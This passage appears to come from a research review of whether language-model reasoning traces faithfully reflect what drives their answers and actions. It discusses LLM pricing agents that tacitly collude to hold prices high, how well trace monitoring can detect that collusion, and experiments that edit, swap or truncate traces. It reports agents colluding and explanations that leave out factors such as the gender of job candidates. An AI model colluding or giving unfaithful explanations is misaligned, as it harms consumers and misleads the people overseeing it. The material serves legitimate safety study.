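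The intent scores are even more clearly related to Δ, with a rank correlation of −0.80, which means that models with higher profits tended to describe their competitive stance more accurately. Collusion and faithfulness therefore go together in this sample, although Lee and Park write that they diverge on this dimension as well.

For the three-firm games, Lee and Park used a simpler comparison on eight of the models, with six runs each. Their stated graph recorded which competitors each firm's traces mentioned, and their behavioural graph recorded which firms' prices Granger-caused which others. GPT-5 again had the highest similarity between the two graphs (0.594), with a Δ of 0.271. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest Δ (0.359), with a similarity of 0.406. Across all runs, the correlation between similarity and Δ was 0.25 (p = 0.083).

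These similarity scores are hard to trust. In a printed GPT-5 run, all six possible arrows appear in both graphs, which should give a similarity of 1, but the published score is 0.682. The arrows also have opposite meanings in the two graphs. If firm 1 watches firm 2's price, the stated graph has an arrow from 1 to 2, while the Granger test checks for influence from 2 to 1.

Profits also vary a great deal across runs. Under the profit-oriented prompt, Sonnet 4.5's three-firm Δ averaged 0.406 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.69, so the average is about one standard error above zero. Lee and Park also report that collusion weakened in all three proprietary models when a third firm joined. With the corrected two-firm figures, this holds clearly only for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's Δ falls only from 0.30 to 0.27, and Haiku's rises from 0.08 to 0.19.

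### Accurate reasons for high prices

A trace can give the true reasons for a harmful decision. Suppose an agent writes that it will hold its price at 1.90 because its rival would match any cut and both would then earn less. If the agent does keep its price up because of the rival's likely response, the trace is faithful, and it also clearly describes tacit collusion. A faithfulness score measures whether the stated reasons are accurate, so there is little reason to expect it to detect high prices.

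Structural faithfulness is even less informative about the agent's motives, because much of it concerns how the market works. The simulator calculates demand and profit from the prices, and three of the six pairs of variables do not include the agent's own price. An agent can score well on those pairs by knowing that a rival's price affects its sales, whether or not it uses that knowledge to set its own price.

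Lee and Park conclude that monitoring reasoning traces cannot serve as a standalone safeguard against collusion. That may be true, but they did not test a monitor, which would mean giving the traces to a reader, asking which agents were colluding, and comparing the answers with the prices. Their results are fairly encouraging for such a reader. They found no cooperative language in any of the six open-weight models' traces, and after the correction none of those models earned more than the competitive profit on average. The Claude models stated cooperative intentions and priced accordingly, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could recognise coordination from the reasoning alone. GPT-5 is a harder case because it set high prices but its stated intentions were less consistent. The experiment shows that a regulator should not use faithfulness scores to decide which agents to investigate,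 which is a narrower conclusion than theirs.

The results may also depend on the setup. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the firm with the lower price wins every customer, in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Agents that saw the raw price history and set one price per round sustained high prices against copies of themselves. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices only every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. The same model can look collusive or competitive depending on how a company deploys it, so Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine deployment choices as well as the model and its prompt.

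### Prediction is not intervention

A Granger test shows only that one series helps to predict another, so it does not by itself support Lee and Park's description of the behavioural graph as showing what actually governs an agent's prices. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) calls Granger causality a measure of statistical dependence and contrasts it with intervention. *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (2012) treats Granger links as "potentially causal". Interpreting these links as the effects of interventions requires further assumptions, including that the data cover all the relevant variables.

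Lee and Park argue that their simulation largely meets this requirement, because they log everything the agents see and the market has no hidden shocks. But the two firms are copies of one model with the same instructions, so they may behave alike without responding to each other. Suppose both tend to lower their prices after a few profitable rounds, and one happens to do so a round earlier. That firm's price will then help predict the other's, even if neither agent considers its rival. In a similar market with two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra found that when one firm's average price was high, the other's usually was too. Garra interprets this as the firms tracking each other, but a shared habit could produce the same pattern.

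In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how differences between agents affect their prices. Two agents instructed to maximise long-run profit priced 22% above the competitive level. When one agent had a short horizon instead, prices were only 10% above that level. A difference in model size had almost no effect, and prices remained 21% above it. Keppo and colleagues also read the agents' traces, but treat them only as suggestive evidence of how the agents reached those prices.

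Stable collusion creates the opposite problem, because a Granger test works only when prices vary. If two firms settle at the monopoly price and stay there, neither price can improve a forecast of the other, even if each firm holds its price only because it expects the other to retaliate. That could explain Sonnet 4.5's low structural score. In Lee and Park's representative three-firm results, the model reached a near-monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there, and the test found only one of six possible links, whereas it found all six for GPT-5, whose prices collapsed and recovered. Sonnet 4.5's traces may therefore have given the real reason for its prices, even though the price record contained little evidence of it.

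The stated graph also contains errors. Lee and Park checked the extraction on 40 traces and found 119 correct causal claims, 18 false ones and 9 omissions. In 13 of the 18 false claims, the extractor had named the wrong cause. At the same rate, 300 traces would produce about 135 false claims, and any claim that appears five times, true or false, becomes part of the graph. The ranking also changes under a stricter rule. When Lee and Park kept only claims that appeared in at least a fifth of the traces, GPT-5's score fell to 0.765, just below Qwen-2.5 14B's 0.777.

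### Changing the factor that the trace cites

Pres and colleagues propose a more direct test of reasoning traces. The experimenter finds the factor that, according to the trace, decided the answer, writes a new prompt in which that factor differs, and checks whether the agent's new answer changes as the original reasoning implies. Unlike the comparison of graphs, this test is an intervention, although it changes the situation instead of the trace.

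*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model's stated reasons match its behaviour. In the opening example, GPT-3.5 was asked which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials and explained its choice by the candidates' skills, personalities and ages. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, in 70% of trials. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

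To apply this systematically, they used a language model to identify the separate facts in a question and rewrite the question with one fact changed or removed. They asked each version 50 times. The causal effect of a fact is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new answers and the original ones,

Σ P_new(answer) × log[P_new(answer) / P_original(answer)],

which is 0 if the change makes no difference. They also measured how often the explanations cited each fact as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across the facts in a question, so it is high when a model mostly cites the facts that affect its answers.

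On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The sample was small, and the 90% interval for GPT-4o runs from 0.05 to 0.65. In one question about a patient with an eating disorder, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answers, but never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect, at 0.32.

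Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether reading a model's trace helps another language model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. Because some answers are easy to predict without any reasoning, the baseline was a second reader that saw only the original answer. On varied changes to logic questions and to questions about justice, the trace initially improved predictions of gpt-oss-120b's answers by only 1.5 percentage points.

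Hase and Potts also inserted cues such as a user's opinion. On the logic questions, the reader initially detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. After they trained the model to write traces that made its behaviour predictable, detection rose to 87%. The training helped much less with cues against an answer. Another model's score on a combined measure of detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. This could matter for pricing, where fear of a price war is a reason against cutting prices.

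Lee and Park suggest probing their agents with hypothetical competitor moves, but leave this to future work. Suppose an agent and its rival both charge 1.90, and the agent writes, "I will hold my price, because my rival matches every cut and a price war would hurt us both." An experimenter could make these changes to the market record:

| Change to the record | What the stated reason implies |
|---|---|
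| After the agent's earlier cuts, the rival kept its price at 1.90 | The agent should now cut its price |
| The rival cut its price to 1.50 in the last round | The agent should lower its price in response |
| The product has a different name | The price should stay the same |

In the first case, a cut to about 1.65 would maximise the agent's profit for the round. If the agent averages 1.90 over a hundred replays of the original record and 1.68 over a hundred of the changed one, its price depends on the rival's behaviour, as it claimed. If it still averages 1.89 on the changed record, the threat of retaliation probably did not keep its price high. Replaying the original record is essential because agents often change their decisions by chance, as the poker experiment with altered opponent profiles showed.

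The changed record also has to be consistent. If it shows the rival keeping its price at 1.90 after a cut, the agent must have sold more in those rounds, so the experimenter has to recalculate the agent's sales and profits. Otherwise the agent may react to the inconsistency. Lee and Park's prompt shows only the previous round, so it can't be used for this test. The prompt Garra used shows the last 100 rounds. It comes from an experiment by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, who also replaced the agents' written plans and replayed their decisions.

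Passing the test shows that the stated reason accurately describes what the agent's price depends on, but not that writing the reason affected the price. The agent writes a new trace for the changed record, so the experiment measures only the total effect of the change on the price.

Failing the test is not conclusive either, because an agent may have more than one sufficient reason. For example, if avoiding a price war and already having high profits would each be enough to make an agent hold its price, removing the threat of a price war changes nothing. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs two tests on each factor in a prompt. The first changes the factor to see whether the decision changes. The second keeps the factor and removes the other changeable information to see whether the decision stays the same. The paper tested models in an advisory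 role. In 57.6% of responses on the first test and 58.1% on the second, at least one factor that the explanation left out mattered more than the weakest factor it cited.

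## Replacing an agent's reasoning and replaying the decision

An experimenter can separate the effect of an agent's reasoning from the effect of its situation by keeping the situation fixed, editing the written reasoning and having the agent decide again. Many of the methods for doing this come from work on exam questions, where the model gives an answer rather than a move.

### Four edits to a trace

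Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences each, and edited them in four ways, each to test for one way a trace could mislead its reader.

- **Truncation.** They cut the trace after each sentence and asked for the answer at once. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences probably did not produce it.
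- **Adding mistakes.** A second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the first model continued from there. If the error makes no difference to the answer, the model may be ignoring its trace.
- **Paraphrasing.** A model that could not see the question reworded the opening of the trace. If the original wording carried hidden information, accuracy should fall.
- **Filler.** They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots. If the benefit of a trace comes only from the extra computation, dots should raise accuracy too.

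Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged and dots did not raise it, so neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computation explained why this model did better with a trace. The effects of the other two edits varied widely between sets of questions. The first two columns of figures in the table below show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the points in the trace where the edit could fall.

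| Questions | Truncation | Added mistake | Accuracy gain from a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 point |
| Completing everyday texts | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 points |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. When the 24% in the trace was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. On the easy science questions, by contrast, it nearly always gave the same answer however the trace was altered. On the logic questions, the trace influenced the model's answers without improving them.

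Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often each model's answer changed when it wrote a trace first. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. They suggest that a more capable model can often answer confidently without the trace and so depends on it less.

### What later work changed

The result for filler no longer holds for every model. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on an addition task from 21.1% to 24.1%, and that counting filler raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question did not help. These models can evidently use the extra positions to compute without leaving a readable record.

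Researchers also use the filler edit to test whether the model needed its trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the trace with a single set of three dots and counts the trace as faithful only if the answer changes. But a model that reaches the same answer without its trace may still have relied on the trace when it was there, just as a person who can add two numbers in their head may still have used the sum they wrote down.

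For truncation, *LIFT* (2025) uses a finer measure, the fall in the log-probability of the answer:

log P(answer | question, full trace) − log P(answer | question, trace before step i).

If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the measure is log(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41, even though the model would usually still give the same answer. Truncation also avoids putting an unnatural sentence into the trace.

Adding mistakes has become harder to interpret because models trained to reason often correct themselves. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) therefore measures recovery by altering one step of a model's own correct trace and letting the same model continue. In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini instead planted an error and asked eleven models for two answers, one that followed the corrupted reasoning and one worked out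 from scratch. The models followed the corrupted reasoning in 56.1% of 1,320 trials. The newest did so in 67–69% and the smallest in 35–42%, which appears to reverse the earlier finding on model size. But the models were told to follow the trace, so these rates measure how well they can do so, and they might behave differently without that instruction.

### Pricing agents that carry written plans

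Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used this kind of edit in a strategic game in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (January 2024, revised August 2026). Two copies of GPT-4 played the pricing game that Lee and Park later used, in runs of 300 rounds.

GPT-4 starts every round with no memory of the last one, so the experimenters gave each agent two text files, one for plans and one for insights. In each round, the agent reads both files and the market record, writes down its observations, rewrites the files for its next prompt, and sets a price. A plan that the agent writes as part of its reasoning in round 7 becomes part of its prompt in round 8, and an experimenter can replace the plan between the two rounds.

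The files help the agent play well. In a version of the game with no rival, the agent settled on the profit-maximising price in 12 of 12 runs with both files, 12 of 12 without the insights, 11 of 12 without the plans, and 6 of 12 without either.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, each in 21 runs. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The profit prompt added that it should not take actions that undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt mentioned risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the profit prompt led to substantially higher prices and profits near the monopoly level. New agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more, so a difference in knowledge did not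 explain the result.

Garra found the same gap between the prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, although at lower prices. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% for the undercutting prompt.

### What the agents wrote about price wars

Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the plans from the 42 runs for "price war" or "pricing war" and found 239 that contained either phrase, 59.8% of them from the profit prompt. An agent that mentions a price war might want to start one, so they converted each of these sentences into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning and compared it with the lists for phrases such as "Avoid a price war" and "Start a price war". Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to the phrases about avoiding one. The method classified all 14 test sentences correctly, though eight of those were the phrases that defined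 the two categories.

They also sorted all the sentences into 20 groups by meaning. The group most typical of the undercutting prompt was about continuing to undercut the competitor, and the one most typical of the profit prompt was about keeping prices within a profitable range.

So the agents that charged more also wrote more about avoiding price wars. But the prompt could have caused both.

### Implantation

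To find out whether the text itself affects prices, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation:

1. Choose a sentence about avoiding price wars from the plans that agents wrote under the profit prompt.
2. Choose a run, one of its two agents, and a round from 2 to 13.
3. Restore the agent's prompt as it stood just before that round, with the same market record.
4. Replace the contents of the plans file with the chosen sentence, and empty the insights file.
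5. Have the model write its response and name a price.
6. Subtract the price that the agent set in that round of the original run.

They repeated this for every combination of three sentences, 42 runs, two agents and 12 rounds:

3 × 42 × 2 × 12 = 3,024 replays.

One of the three sentences advised against drastic price cuts, "to prevent a price war and potential loss in profit". They then did the same with four sentences about undercutting, which gave 4 × 42 × 2 × 12 = 4,032 replays. Some runs used larger currency units, so all prices are rescaled to a production cost of 1. The table shows the average change in price.

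| Implanted text | All runs | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Difference | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.083 |

Fish and colleagues describe each overall effect as about 5% of the monopoly markup, which is the monopoly price minus the cost. If the monopoly price is 1.92, as they report elsewhere, each effect is closer to 4% of the markup. An effect of 0.039 is roughly 9% of the difference between the competitive and monopoly prices, which is about 0.45.

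### Did the text move the prices?

Each replay removed the agent's own notes as well as adding a new plan, and removing the notes could have moved prices by itself. But it would have moved them in the same direction whichever text replaced the notes, and the two kinds of text moved prices in opposite directions. The difference between their effects is the most reliable number in the experiment because it doesn't depend on the effect of removing the notes. If removing the notes alone had raised prices by 0.01, for example, the price-war text would account for +0.029 and the undercutting text for −0.048, and the difference would still be 0.077.

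Comparing the two kinds of text also deals with a weakness in the baseline. The experimenters compared each replay with the original price without rerunning the unedited prompt. The original price is a fair sample of what the agent would do from that position if the model hasn't changed. But they collected the original prices around the end of 2023 and ran the replays in September and October 2024. Any drift in the model over those months would have affected replays with both kinds of text. The reported significance levels are less reliable, because the test treats all 3,024 replays as independent when they come from only 42 runs and use each original price three times.

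The experiment does not isolate the effect of fearing a price war, because all three implanted sentences also contain an instruction, either to avoid drastic price drops or to avoid constant undercutting. An agent that followed the instruction and ignored the reason would produce the same result. To test the reason separately, one could implant "Avoid drastic drops in our price" in some replays and "The competitor is likely to start a price war if we cut our price" in others.

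The experiment also doesn't show how the plan affected the price. After reading the implanted sentence, the agent writes new observations and a new plan before it names a price, and the sentence may have worked through that new reasoning or bypassed it. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of a plan from the previous round and leaves open the effect of the reasoning in the current round.

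### How much of the high pricing does it explain?

Fish and colleagues conclude that their agents keep prices high in part because of concerns about price wars. The replays show that text expressing such concerns can change prices. It is much less certain that this text caused the high prices in the original runs, because the agents seldom wrote it. At most 239 of their 25,200 plans (42 × 2 × 300), fewer than one in a hundred, mentioned a price war.

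Their answer is that the profit prompt makes agents averse to price wars even when they don't write about them. That would explain why the price-war sentences had a smaller effect with this prompt (0.020) than with the undercutting prompt (0.058). Another possible explanation is that the replays erased the agents' own notes. If those notes held prices up with the profit prompt and down with the undercutting prompt, erasing them would lower the first group's prices and raise the second's, whatever text replaced them. This would not affect the difference between the two implanted texts, which is similar for both prompts. A third set of replays with a sentence irrelevant to pricing would have helped to decide between the explanations. If the second one is right, the agents' own notes contributed to the price gap between the prompts, which would be a more interesting finding than the effect of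 sentences chosen by the experimenters.

A third prompt gives some evidence against a close link between fears of price wars and high prices. It was based on the undercutting prompt but told the agent to prefer earlier profits to later ones. Plans written under it were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about a price war as those written under the undercutting prompt, yet average prices were nearly the same (1.685 and 1.689, respectively).

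The replays also cover only the first rounds, when the agent has at most 12 rounds of market history, and each replay stops after a single price. Fish and colleagues measured the high prices over the last 50 rounds of each run. A small early price increase might grow or disappear as the two agents respond to each other.

In February 2026 the experimenters ran the game with GPT-5.2, a newer model that reasons at length before answering. Over 21 runs with the profit prompt, prices averaged 1.79, again well above the competitive price of 1.47. They repeated only the pricing experiment, without the implantation or the undercutting prompt, so the causal evidence comes from a 2023 version of GPT-4.

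### Do the agents punish price cuts?

A fear of price wars would be reasonable if rivals did retaliate. Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation by fitting a regression to the prices from round 101 onwards:

price = constant + a × (own last price) + b × (rival's last price),

with a separate constant for each firm in each run.

| | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| a, own last price | 0.484 | 0.280 |
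| b, rival's last price | 0.103 | 0.022 |

With the profit prompt, a rival's price cut of 0.10 predicts that the agent's price will be about 0.010 lower in the next round. Agents also tend to stay near their own last price, so about half of that reduction persists into the following round, and so on. The response is weaker with the undercutting prompt and significant only at the 10% level. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with agents rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, with the agents that express more concern about price wars doing so more strongly.

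Retaliation on this scale would not deter anyone, however. Suppose both firms charge 1.925 and one cuts its price to 1.65 for good. According to the regression, its rival eventually comes down by

0.103 × 0.275 / (1 − 0.484) ≈ 0.055,

to 1.87. The first firm then earns 0.391 per round, compared with 0.337 before the cut. The regression mostly reflects the small price changes that occurred late in these runs, and a drastic cut might provoke a much stronger response. Like a Granger test, it also shows only prediction. The same saved prompts would allow a direct test: change the rival's last price and replay the round.

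### Reasoning written for the opposite state

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, replaced the reasoning that an agent writes immediately before it acts. The agent must move unlocked log files in a small file system into an archive without touching locked ones. The opening message identifies the locked files, and later messages report that a file's lock has been switched without giving its new setting. The agent has no opponent, but as in many games, it has to work out a hidden state from past events, and a program can check every move.

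The first experiment tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered by giving two models the same 400 saved positions and varying the text before the command. With no reasoning, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked one. With the model's own reasoning, the figure was 6%. Replacing the reasoning with dots of the same length gave 47%, and using reasoning from a different episode gave 82%, though from only 28 attempts. An accurate table of every file's lock lowered the figure only to 32%, so the reasoning evidently did more than remind the model of the facts.

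The swap used pairs of histories that were identical except for whether one log file started out locked. The model wrote its reasoning separately for each history. The reasoning was then swapped within each pair, and the model produced only the command, so it could not correct the text. In the first set of pairs, the lock never changed. The table counts the pairs in which the agent moved the file.

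| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B, file locked | Qwen3-8B, file unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 18 | 9 | 31 |
| Own | 0 | 45 | 0 | 41 |
| Written for the opposite state | 43 | at most 2 | 41 | at most 2 |
| Number of pairs | 114 | 114 | 104 | 104 |

Neither model ever moved the locked file when it kept its own reasoning. But both moved it about as often as they moved an unlocked file when given reasoning written for the unlocked version, despite a plain statement in the prompt that the file was locked.

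These counts can be split into direct and mediated effects, as in the invented example of the friendly and hostile opponents. For Qwen3-8B, the total effect of unlocking the file is 45 more moves in 114 pairs. The direct effect, from unlocking the file while keeping the reasoning the same, is at most two moves. The mediated effect is the remaining 43 or more, about 95% of the total. The counts understate the direct effect because they include only the model's most likely command. Changing the history to the unlocked version, while keeping the reasoning written for the locked version, raised the log-probability of moving the file by 7.5. Changing the reasoning instead, with the file still locked, raised it by 15.7.

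In the second set of pairs, the agent received a message that the file's lock had been switched once. The agent had to work out that the lock was now in the opposite state from the one stated at the start.

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B, now locked | Qwen3-8B, now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, now unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
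| Written for the opposite state | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Number of pairs | 122 | 122 | 303 | 303 |

Without reasoning, both models tended to act on the outdated setting. Qwen3-8B's own reasoning corrected this, and the swap reversed its moves again. The swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B. Mouseli and Moayedi treat this model as an exception, but the counts don't show that it ignored the text. Its own reasoning led it to move the file in only 7 of the locked cases and 12 of the unlocked ones, and after the swap it moved the file in 12 locked cases and 7 unlocked ones. The traces for the two versions usually led to the same decision, so swapping them could not have had much effect.

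A swap replaces the whole trace, including its conclusion about what to do next. To test whether the stated facts mattered on their own, Mouseli and Moayedi went back to the first set of pairs and changed only the statements about the file's lock in the model's own reasoning, from "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse. The agent's choice of whether to move the file changed in only one pair. One edited trace listed a file as unlocked but still included the words "don't touch", and the agent left the file alone. The command seems to follow the plan in the trace more than the facts supporting it. Those facts may still have shaped the plan when the model first wrote it, but editing a finished trace can't test that.

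This is stronger evidence than the pricing experiment that a trace causes an action, because the replacement text comes from the same model in an almost identical situation and the swap runs in both directions. But the evidence comes from two fairly small models by one developer, in a task where they do poorly without reasoning. A model that could track the locks without writing anything down might depend on its trace much less.

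### Project Ariadne

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) concludes that an agent's written reasoning often has little influence on its answer, and calls this "Reasoning Theater". The method replaces one step of a reasoning trace with a contradictory one, has the agent regenerate the remaining steps, and compares the new answer with the original. Khanzadeh defines four kinds of edit: flipping the logic of a step, reversing a fact, negating a premise, and swapping cause and effect. The experiments used only logic flips, and only on the first step.

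The agent ran on GPT-4o and answered questions in three subjects. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the similarity S of the two answers from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is 1 − S, so an answer that hardly changes scores close to 0. If S is above a threshold and the edit was strong enough, the case counts as causal decoupling, meaning the answer stayed the same despite contradictory reasoning.

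| Subject | Average faithfulness score | Rate of decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the edit turned the opening step into a denial that humans cause global warming. The agent's final answer was still almost identical to the original (similarity 0.97).

This result does not establish decoupling, because the agent wrote new steps after the edit. Khanzadeh reports that in those steps it often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original view, so the answer may well depend on the written correction. The experiment shows only that the opening step did not determine the answer. A swap like Mouseli and Moayedi's, with the answer requested immediately after the altered trace, would have tested the stronger claim that the reasoning had no effect.

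The figures are also hard to rely on. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but reports its overall decoupling rate of 76.7% for only 30 traces. The rates by subject cannot come from the same 30, since a rate of 96% requires at least 23 cases and a rate of 92% at least 12, which makes 35. The paper does not give its thresholds for similarity or edit strength. It also does not compare the results with unedited reruns, so some of the change in the mathematics answers could be due to chance.

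The contrast between subjects is still believable because it matches what Lanham and colleagues found with a different model, where edits to the trace mattered most for algebra and least for easy science questions. GPT-4o can recall what causes global warming without written reasoning, but an agent in an unfamiliar position against an unknown opponent has no such answer to recall. Decoupling rates from general-knowledge questions are therefore weak evidence of how an agent chooses its moves.

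## Cutting lookahead out of the reasoning: a board-game experiment

An agent in an unfamiliar board position often works out its move by writing about what might happen next, such as "If I play here, my opponent must block there, and then I can attack on the other side." Chen and colleagues tested whether agents act on this written lookahead. They compared the lookahead in the agents' reasoning traces with the moves that followed, then deleted parts of the traces and had the agents choose again.

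### The game and the players

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. The first to get four in a line, in any direction, wins. Players can use any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces fall to the bottom. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used the game to study how people plan, because the rules are simple but strong play requires thinking several moves ahead. They estimated that the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions.

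Chen and colleagues ran a tournament among 27 models. At each turn, the agent received the rules and the current board, written as a line of text. In "9/3W5/4B4/9", for example, each number is a count of empty squares, so White has one piece in the second row and Black has one in the third. The agent could reason before giving the row and column of its move.

The analysis of reasoning covers only 14 of the 27 models, because the developers of the others, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did not release full traces. Two models count twice among the 14. GPT-OSS-120B appears at medium and high reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-V3.1 appears with and without extended thinking.

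### From a trace to a search tree

A search tree records the moves a player considers and the replies it considers to each. Suppose White's trace says: "I could play (1,4). Black would block at (1,5), and I would answer at (2,5). Another idea is (2,3), when Black could reply at (2,4) or (2,2). Or maybe (0,6)." The tree is:

- White (1,4)
  - Black (1,5)
    - White (2,5)
- White (2,3)
  - Black (2,4)
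  - Black (2,2)
- White (0,6)

The agent's candidate moves are at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2 and the agent's answers at depth 3. This tree reaches depth 3 and has a breadth of three because White considers three candidates.

GPT-5 read each trace and wrote out its tree. A program that just collected coordinates would not have worked, because agents also name squares when working out where the pieces are. Such a program found 18.1 coordinates per trace, whereas a human annotator found 6.3 moves that the agent was considering.

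The annotator transcribed 140 trees by hand, ten for each model. GPT-5 produced the same tree in 75% of cases, and its median error in the rest was one move. It recovered 97% of the annotator's moves at depth 1 and 84% at depth 4. It also added spurious moves about as often as it missed real ones, and its totals at each depth were close to the annotator's, so it is unlikely that missed deep moves made the agents look short-sighted.

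### Two rules for choosing from the same tree

To predict a move from a tree, the researchers needed a value for each position. They used a heuristic of the kind that van Opheusden's group had developed for human players. It counts patterns on the board, such as three pieces in a line with the fourth square empty, and gives each pattern a weight. In outline,

h = centre term + C × (weighted count of the agent's patterns) − (weighted count of the opponent's patterns).

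The centre term adds value for pieces near the middle, and C sets how much the agent's own threats count relative to its opponent's. If C is 1.5 and three in a row has a weight of 2, each three in a row the agent makes adds 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 to the value.

The shallow rule, which Chen and colleagues call myopic, gives each candidate the value of the board immediately after the agent plays it, and ignores the rest of the tree. The full-tree rule starts from the ends of the tree and works backwards. Where the opponent moves, it assumes the reply that is worst for the agent, and where the agent moves, it takes the best. Game theorists call this procedure minimax. With invented values for the tree above, the two rules disagree:

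| Candidate | Value right after the move | Values at the ends of its branch | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,4) | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (2,3) | 2.0 | 1.5 and 1.8 | 1.5 |
| (0,6) | 1.0 | no replies considered | 1.0 |

The shallow rule favors (1,4), which looks strong on the board, but the full-tree rule favors (2,3) because Black's reply to (1,4) leaves White in a bad position.

Players do not always choose the move with the highest value, so the softmax formula converts each rule's move values into probabilities. The shallow rule gives (1,4) a probability of e³ / (e³ + e² + e¹) = 67%, (2,3) 24% and (0,6) 9%. The full-tree rule gives them 8%, 57% and 35%. If the agent plays (1,4), that turn strongly favours the shallow rule. For each agent, the researchers adjusted the weights until each rule predicted that agent's moves as well as possible, then compared the rules.

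They also fitted a discounted version, in which a number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the deeper positions count. A simple way to write such a blend is

value of a position = (1 − γ) × h + γ × (value after the next player's best move).

This is the shallow rule when γ = 0 and the full-tree rule when γ = 1. Suppose that in the example the position right after Black's block at (1,5) is also worth −0.5. Then γ = 0.2 gives (1,4) a value of 2.30 and (2,3) a value of 1.90, so the agent would still fall into the trap. The advantage of this version is that the agent's moves determine the weight given to lookahead.

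### The shallow rule predicts the moves better

The agents mostly chose moves as though they had never written the deeper part of their search. For 13 of the 14 models, the shallow rule fitted the moves better than the full-tree rule. The other model, Llama-3.3-70B, had fewer than 20 usable turns. Only the shallow rule predicted the agent's move on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 turns where only the full-tree rule did. The discounted version gave almost no weight to the deeper positions.

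Breadth also predicted how often a model won, but depth did not. This makes sense if the agents judge each move by its immediate result, because they could then gain by comparing more moves but not by following one of them further. With so few models, however, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate benefit from depth. Models that consider more moves may also win more for unrelated reasons.

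The heuristic came from research on people, so it might fit the agents poorly and make their lookahead seem useless. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a generic heuristic, which counted each player's pieces in every line of four squares and gave each combination of counts a weight fitted to the agent's own choices. The shallow rule again fitted all 13 models better. The discount γ fell to exactly 0 for ten of them. It was 0.21 for another, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, so a few agents may use some of what they write.

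Most candidate moves in the trees have no recorded replies, and neither heuristic deals with this problem. In the 140 hand-checked traces, the annotator found 800 candidate moves but only 186 opponent replies. The full-tree rule therefore has to compare positions where the opponent has answered with positions where the opponent has not. In the example, (0,6) rises from 9% to 35% under the full-tree rule partly because White never considered how Black would reply. If agents explore their favourite move most thoroughly, the full-tree rule will tend to mark down the move they go on to play. A sensible player using lookahead would know that the opponent can reply to the other moves too.

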